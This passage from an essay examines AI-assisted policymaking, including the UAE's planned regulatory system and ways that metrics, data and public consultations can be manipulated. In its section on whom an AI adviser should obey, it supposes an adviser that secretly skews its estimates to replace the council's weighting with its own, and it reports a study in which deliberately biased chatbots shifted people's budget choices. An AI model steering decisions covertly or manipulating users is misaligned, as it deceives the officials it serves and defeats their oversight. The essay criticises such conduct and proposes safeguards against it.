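On the other side, group 1 would lose out if its choices were respected, since it gains nothing from A. Many of those choices are also less settled than they look. Leicester and Levell cite a survey in which around two-thirds of adult smokers in England said they would like to give up. In an American study that Gruber and Mullainathan cite, 56% of high-school seniors who smoked said they would quit within five years, but only 31% did. Few choices affect only the person who makes them. A gambler's losses, for example, also leave the gambler's children with less. A council allowed to consider only harm to others would have an incentive to exaggerate that harm.

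The strongest reason to count a gain is that the person wanted the help before the council offered it. A rule that includes those gains and leaves out the unwanted ones respects people's own standards and still allows for weakness of will. With the invented figures, it puts A first by 1,700 WELLBYs. An official could use these tests to find out whether the rule applies and whether C needs to restrict everyone:

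1. **Who gains?** Survey people who never drink late or gamble separately from those who do. If most of the benefit goes to the first group, the council can defend C as protection from harm.
2. **Did they want it?** Before announcing the policy, ask late drinkers and gamblers whether they would like to cut down. Then offer a free limit that is hard to undo, such as a year's ban from betting shops, and see who signs up. People who sign up have shown more than people who only say yes.
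3. **Does information change the choice?** Give a random sample the estimated effects in plain words. If they carry on as before, ignorance is probably not the reason, though weak self-control still could be.
4. **How much do people differ?** Estimate how many lose, as well as the average effect. A ban is harder to justify if a large minority does worse.
5. **Would a voluntary version do?** One that spared group 3 would avoid the loss of 4,000 WELLBYs. It would match C if it kept 87% of the 30,000 points that C's winners gain, and beat A if it kept more than 84%. A scheme that most late drinkers ignored would not manage that.
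6. **Would they keep it?** Give the policy an end date and ask the people it restricts whether to renew it. Their answers need some caution, because people get used to rules. If most of those who had not wanted the limits still oppose them after a year, higher scores are a poor reason to continue.

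## Keeping the system from serving whoever controls it

Tests like these protect late drinkers only if the people running the system want honest answers. A council that has already decided on programme C could skip the survey, or word it so that most people agree. Whoever chooses the outcome, the weights and the model may also care more about staying in office than about group 1. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a useful case because its government has announced a fuller version of the policy loop than any other, and residents cannot vote its rulers out.

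### What the UAE is building

In April 2025 the UAE's Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the office would use AI to connect every federal and local law with court rulings, government procedures and public services. He said the system would track "the daily impact of laws on our people and economy" and regularly suggest amendments. The Cabinet expected it to make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

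Officials explained their reasons a month later, according to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). The country had so many regulations, some redundant or overlapping, that keeping them up to date had become extremely hard. They wanted to simulate a regulation's effects before issuing it and measure them afterwards. They also planned to connect the system to government databases so it could monitor compliance and enforce rules immediately.

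The Cabinet's General Secretariat published a white paper in January 2026, written with the consulting firm PwC and the Emirati technology company Presight. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes its central idea, a "digital twin" of the legal system, which is a live digital copy of the country's laws and how they operate. The twin would propose amendments and simulate their effects on the economy and society, and humans would decide at every critical point. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* adds that the system would monitor each new law against set metrics, and that policymakers could respond with guidance or "local adjustments" to the law. The white paper also ranks clear and coherent law above faster law, which is in tension with the 70% target.

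Most of this is not running yet. In a November speech reported in Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said the government was still developing the system and hoped to offer it to government bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027.

The Cabinet has launched a different tool, the Cabinet AI Advisor. The state news agency WAM reports in *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026) that 32 specialised AI advisers assess each proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental impact and make recommendations to ministers. The Cabinet also approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions. In late November it adopted a strategy to bring AI agents into half of government operations, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).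 The UAE has an AI that recommends policies but is still building the part that would measure whether they worked.

### Who defines success, sees the data and can object

Al Hammadi said the government should judge laws by their effect on people's quality of life. The government does not say in its announcements how it will measure this or what weights it will use. The office designing the system belongs to the Cabinet.

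The choice of whom to count could matter as much as the choice of metric, because noncitizens make up an overwhelming majority of residents. Suppose that citizens are a tenth of the population, and that a new labour rule raises each citizen's life satisfaction by 0.3 points and lowers everyone else's by 0.05. The average effect on citizens is +0.3. The average effect on all residents is

0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.015

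so the rule succeeds or fails depending on who is in the average. Al Hammadi has promised a better life for everyone in the UAE, which points to the second figure, but a promise in a speech does not bind the people who write the formula.

The UAE Cabinet's AI advisers draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources", and confidentiality is one of the system's core principles. An approved list can keep out unreliable web pages and documents planted to mislead the model, but it also lets whoever approves the list decide what evidence ministers see. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) reports that the system connects new topics to past Cabinet decisions, so it could also carry old priorities forward.

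Outside checks on the data are weak in the UAE. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) reports that in June the 2021 federal data protection law still lacked the rules needed to implement it, and that an earlier data office never became fully operational. A new authority has taken over that office's role, but it reports directly to the Cabinet.

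Al Hammadi gave the example of an AI agent that handles an application for a trade licence. The applicant should get fair treatment, know who is responsible, and be able to challenge a wrong or biased decision. That standard is sensible for a single decision, but someone who thinks a whole law rests on a bad metric has fewer options. The UAE Government's *Issuing federal laws and decrees* explains that the Cabinet drafts federal laws and the Federal National Council may pass, amend or reject them. The President then approves them, and the Supreme Council, made up of the rulers of the seven emirates, ratifies them. Between the Supreme Council's sessions, the President and Cabinet can issue urgent laws as decrees.

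Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) describes the Federal National Council as an advisory body with limited elections. Political parties are illegal, and all authority ultimately rests with the seven hereditary rulers. Freedom House also records a mass trial of 84 defendants, 43 of whom received life sentences on charges of forming and supporting a terrorist organisation. State Media Monitor (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders ranked the UAE 158th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2026. Human sign-off at every step prevents a machine from making law alone, but the people who sign off answer to the rulers, and the public has no safe and effective way to overrule them.

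### What supporters and critics expect

Supporters expect better-informed decisions. In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), the AI strategist Yaser Alshehhi says the Cabinet's advisers can show ministers how a transport policy might affect the economy, infrastructure and society. Another expert, Sultan AlRaeesi, wants the system to come with clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability. A defender could add that people who can't vote out a government have even more reason to want it to notice when a law hurts them.

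In the Financial Times' *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (2025), the Oxford researcher Vincent Straub warns that AI models still make things up and are unreliable. The computer scientist Marina De Vos worries that a system might propose something that makes sense to a machine but not in a human society. Models have improved a great deal since April 2025, so these objections are probably weaker now.

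Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* argues that AI would give hereditary rulers new tools to enact and enforce the policies they already prefer, under a "patina of objectivity". Better models do not answer this objection and may strengthen it. According to the essay, faster drafting is unlikely to help much, because agreeing on a law takes longer than writing it. The greater concern is that AI can write separate provisions for thousands of special cases. The political scientist Amy McKay calls the resulting loopholes "microlegislation", since readers may not notice them until somebody benefits. The essay also describes some promise in the UAE's plan for online platforms where residents could comment on legislation.

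### Choosing the metric that gives the right answer

Elected governments can manipulate such a system too. Suppose the mayor of the region wants programme A because her brother owns the bus company. Without falsifying anything, she can put A first by making any one of three choices that a philosopher could defend: leaving out C's gains to people who hadn't wanted to drink less, ruling out any programme that makes a group worse off, or letting residents vote on their own interests.

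*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes how a designer can compare the defensible aggregation methods and adopt the one most likely to produce the result she wants. Nobody could tell from the formula alone that she had chosen it for that reason.

An auditor can learn more from when the council fixed the objective. If it did so before anyone had estimated the programmes' effects, the mayor had less chance to pick a formula to suit her brother. The auditor can also rerun the comparison with every reasonable objective. If setting the objective involves five choices, each with two defensible answers, there are 2⁵ = 32 objectives to test. A programme that wins with 28 of them is a fairly safe choice. If it wins with only three, and the council used one of those, the council should have to explain why it chose that objective.

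### Falsifying the figures

Officials can also falsify the numbers without changing the metric. In a 2022 study, the economist Luis Martínez compared countries' reported economic growth with satellite measurements of their lights at night, which generally become brighter as an economy grows. He found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35%.

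At that rate, a government whose economy grew by 2% a year would report 2.7%. After 20 years, it would claim that the economy had grown by 70% when it had grown by 49%.

Lights are an imperfect measure of output, and autocracies might have economies that produce less light. Martínez allowed for many differences between countries, and the gap remained. It was also wider where governments had more to gain from exaggerating, which is better explained by falsification than by economic structure. The study cannot show whether rulers ordered the figures altered or junior officials altered them to please their superiors.

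Falsification, unlike the gaming that Goodhart's law describes, requires officials to change only the record. Suppose the region's estimated effects come from a survey of 1,000 residents, 600 of them in group 2. C leads A by 800 WELLBYs, so A would draw level if its estimated effect on group 2 rose by 800 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 0.013 points. That is a total of eight points across the 600 people, so a clerk could put A first by raising nine of those respondents' answers by one point each.

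Satellite images are a good check on reported growth because the officials who report it can't alter them. Life satisfaction can't be checked by satellite. Where people fear punishment for criticising the government, they may overstate their satisfaction, so the scores may be too high even if every clerk is honest. Auditors would have to compare the scores with measures that are harder to fake, such as how many people leave.

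### Shaping the values that the system adds up

A system that takes its weights from the public gives interested parties a reason to change what the public appears to want. Baum sorts the methods for doing this by the question they exploit and by whether they are used before or after the system starts running. The examples in this table are partly Baum's and partly adapted to the region.

| Question | While designing the system | Once it is running |
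|---|---|---|
| Who counts? | Count only allies, or only registered voters | Drive opponents away, stop them from taking part, or kill them |
| How does the system learn their values? | Ask loaded questions | Spread false information, or force people to assimilate |
| How does it combine the answers? | Draw districts that favour one side | Hack the calculation, which Baum treats as a change to the design |

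Past violence has the same effect without anyone intending it. Baum points out that Indigenous peoples would form a much larger share of the world's population if colonisers had not killed so many of them. A system that counts everyone alive today therefore gives less weight to values common among Indigenous peoples, such as concern for nature and for future generations.

AI makes one of these methods much cheaper. Suppose the council sets the weight on group 1 through an online consultation, and 5,000 residents give answers that average 1.2. A gambling company that wants to stop programme C could submit fake responses with a weight of 0. It would need about 1,430 of them, because

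5,000 × 1.2 ÷ 6,430 ≈ 0.933

and A overtakes C just below that. If the council used the median answer instead, an extreme response would pull no harder than a mild one, though enough fakes could still move the result. Checking that each response comes from a real resident would be better, but it would also put off people with reasons to avoid the authorities.

Baum defines manipulation as any action that changes the combined values in the actor's favour, so campaigning and teaching ethics both count. The council therefore needs a standard for separating acceptable from unacceptable influence. It can't get that standard by asking the system what the public wants, because manipulation may already have distorted the answer. Baum concludes that the standard has to come from outside the system, such as from existing law or an ethical theory that doesn't depend on adding up opinions. Before it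 opens the consultation, a council should therefore decide who may take part and which tactics are forbidden.

### Deferring to the model

Officials can give up control without anyone taking it from them. The computer scientist Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested this with about 300 American Democrats and Republicans, who each played a mayor dividing extra money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each person proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then revised it. The researchers had told some chatbots to favour liberal positions and others to favour conservative ones, and kept a third group neutral.

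People who talked to a biased chatbot moved their budgets towards its position, even when that position went against their own party's. Those who knew more about AI seemed to move theirs somewhat less, but the relationship was weak.

The participants were not officials, and their budgets had no real consequences. A finance minister with a staff and a settled opinion might be harder to sway. But the participants had only a short conversation, whereas a minister might consult the same system every day for years. Having 32 advisers also gives little protection if they all run on the same biased model.

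Officials are more likely to defer to the model when they have less time to check its work. If a government cuts the time for every stage of lawmaking by 70%, a lawyer who used to have ten days to check a draft now has three. The simplest way to test whether her review still catches errors is to slip some flawed drafts into her pile and count how many she sends back. If officials approve 45 of 50 flawed drafts, the model and whoever wrote its instructions are in effect making the decisions.

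### Whom an AI adviser should obey

An AI adviser could follow the officeholders who use it, the law, or its own estimate of the public good. AI developers have published rules for their models that combine all three.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as it stood at the end of 2025, sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the organisation that deploys the model, then those of the user. It also says that models should respect the law but not appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality.

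Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to follow reasonable instructions, much as an employee would, but to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Its tests of legitimacy are whether people gain and use power through fair processes, whether courts, elections or a free press can check that power, and whether they act openly. Claude may refuse openly, but it may not deceive or sabotage the people it works for.

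The case for having an AI obey officeholders is that they can lose their jobs over a bad policy, while an AI adviser that quietly followed its own goals would escape every check that applies to them. But rulers have always needed clerks, police officers and statisticians to carry out their orders, and some refuse. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands". An AI that always obeyed would remove the check that refusal provides, and so would one that enforced rules directly through government databases.

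Having the system obey the law helps because the law also binds the minister and anyone can read it. This safeguard is weaker where the ruler makes the law, and weaker still where the AI drafts it. The law also leaves most of the important questions open, since hardly any statute specifies how much a point of life satisfaction should count for group 1.

An adviser that followed its own view of the public good could refuse to help with a lawful atrocity, which is an advantage. But nobody has authorised it to settle ordinary disagreements. If it thought the weight on group 1 should be 2, it could get programme B adopted by skewing its estimates for A and C, and the council would never know that the adviser had replaced the council's weight with its own.

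A workable position between these is that an adviser can refuse a task openly and leave the decision with people, but should never steer the result in secret. If the mayor tells it to use a weight of 0.9, it should do so and report that this changes the winner from C to A. If she tells it to leave out homeless residents and label the result "all residents", it should refuse, because the label is false. On this view, drafting a road safety law for the UAE's Cabinet would raise no difficulty, but searching residents' complaints for likely dissidents would.

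Such rules apply only to models whose developers adopt them. A government that runs its own model can set its own rules, and one that downloads an open model can often train it not to refuse. Under its new strategy, the UAE wants to run at least 90% of its agentic AI systems on secure government infrastructure. That is good for security, but it may make it harder for a foreign developer to see how officials use the systems.

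### Giving other people a say over the objective

Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, argues that the people affected by an AI system should control its objective, because ethical promises from those in charge are not enough. The system maximises one measurable objective, while the people it affects want different things, so almost everything it does creates winners and losers. A company that must maximise profit can't be relied on to choose an objective that is good for everyone, however decent its engineers are. To control the objective, the people affected also need control over what Kasy calls the "means of prediction", including data and computing infrastructure.

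Kasy writes mainly about companies, but the argument also applies to a council that wants to be re-elected. By the same argument, publishing the formula is not enough, because residents also need the data to check the council's answer, and computers and expertise to work out a better one. Kasy wants democratic control at many levels of society, and sees strikes, boycotts, lawsuits and journalism as ways to pressure those in power.

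Under this proposal, a majority could still neglect group 1 when voting on the objective, just as it would in a direct vote on the programmes. Kasy says control should belong especially to the people whom the decisions affect in important ways, which would help group 1. But someone has to decide who those people are, and that decision could be manipulated in the way Baum describes.

### Which safeguards would help

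An independent statistics office protects directly against falsification by separating the people who measure results from the people whom the results could embarrass. Every other safeguard depends on its figures. But a government can take the office over. Argentina's government replaced senior staff at the national statistics institute in 2007, and for years afterwards official inflation was far below the private estimates that exposed the misreporting. An office is harder to take over if its head has a long fixed term, if it publishes its methods in advance, and if outside researchers can analyse the anonymised survey answers.

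Publishing the weights is easy and would expose a mayor who says she puts the poorest first but uses a weight of 0.9. She could still use a survey that misses part of group 1, which has the same effect. The council should therefore also publish the data, the calculations and the weights implied by its past decisions. Kasy suggests that implied weights measure "effective social power", because they show whose interests policy has served.

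Rival models help if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two models misses a serious flaw in a policy 20% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If they learned from the same data and always fail together, the figure stays at 20%. The council can measure how often they fail together by giving both models old policies with known flaws. It would gain more by letting the opposition choose the second model and write its instructions, with the same access to the data, because the opposition has a reason to look for mistakes the mayor would rather not find.

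People need to be able to appeal individual decisions, the evidence behind them, and the goal the system is set to maximise. A bar owner, for example, may want to argue that an inspector misread her licence, that a programme doesn't have the effect the council claims, or that life satisfaction is the wrong thing to maximise. A court can handle the first complaint and, with expert help, probably the second. The third is a political question, so it should go back to the council if enough residents sign a petition. Appeals won't work if the mayor can dismiss the judges or if people are afraid to complain.

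Expiry dates put the burden of acting on those who want to keep the system. The council could have programme C, the weights and the system's own mandate all end after four years unless councillors, given a report from the statistics office, vote to renew them. If they did nothing, the region would return to its ordinary procedure. One drawback is that a bar owner can't plan for ten years if the rules may lapse in four. Expiry dates also fail if renewal becomes a formality. Under the UAE's plan for continuous amendment, by contrast, a law that changes through many small adjustments may never come up for review as a whole.

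The mayor should not be the only person who can switch the system off, because she would do so when it embarrassed her and keep it running when it served her. The council could let any third of its members suspend the system for 90 days, which would give a minority some protection without letting it block policy permanently. Staff would have to practise working without the system, because nobody will switch it off if that shuts down the benefits office.

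A region with little money should start with independent measurement and expiry dates. Residents need accurate figures to tell whether the system is failing them, and they may have no occasion to act on what they learn unless there is an expiry date. In a country without competitive elections or independent courts, the rulers can withdraw any of these safeguards after granting them. The checks most likely to survive there are ones the rulers don't control, such as satellite images and surveys of people who have left.
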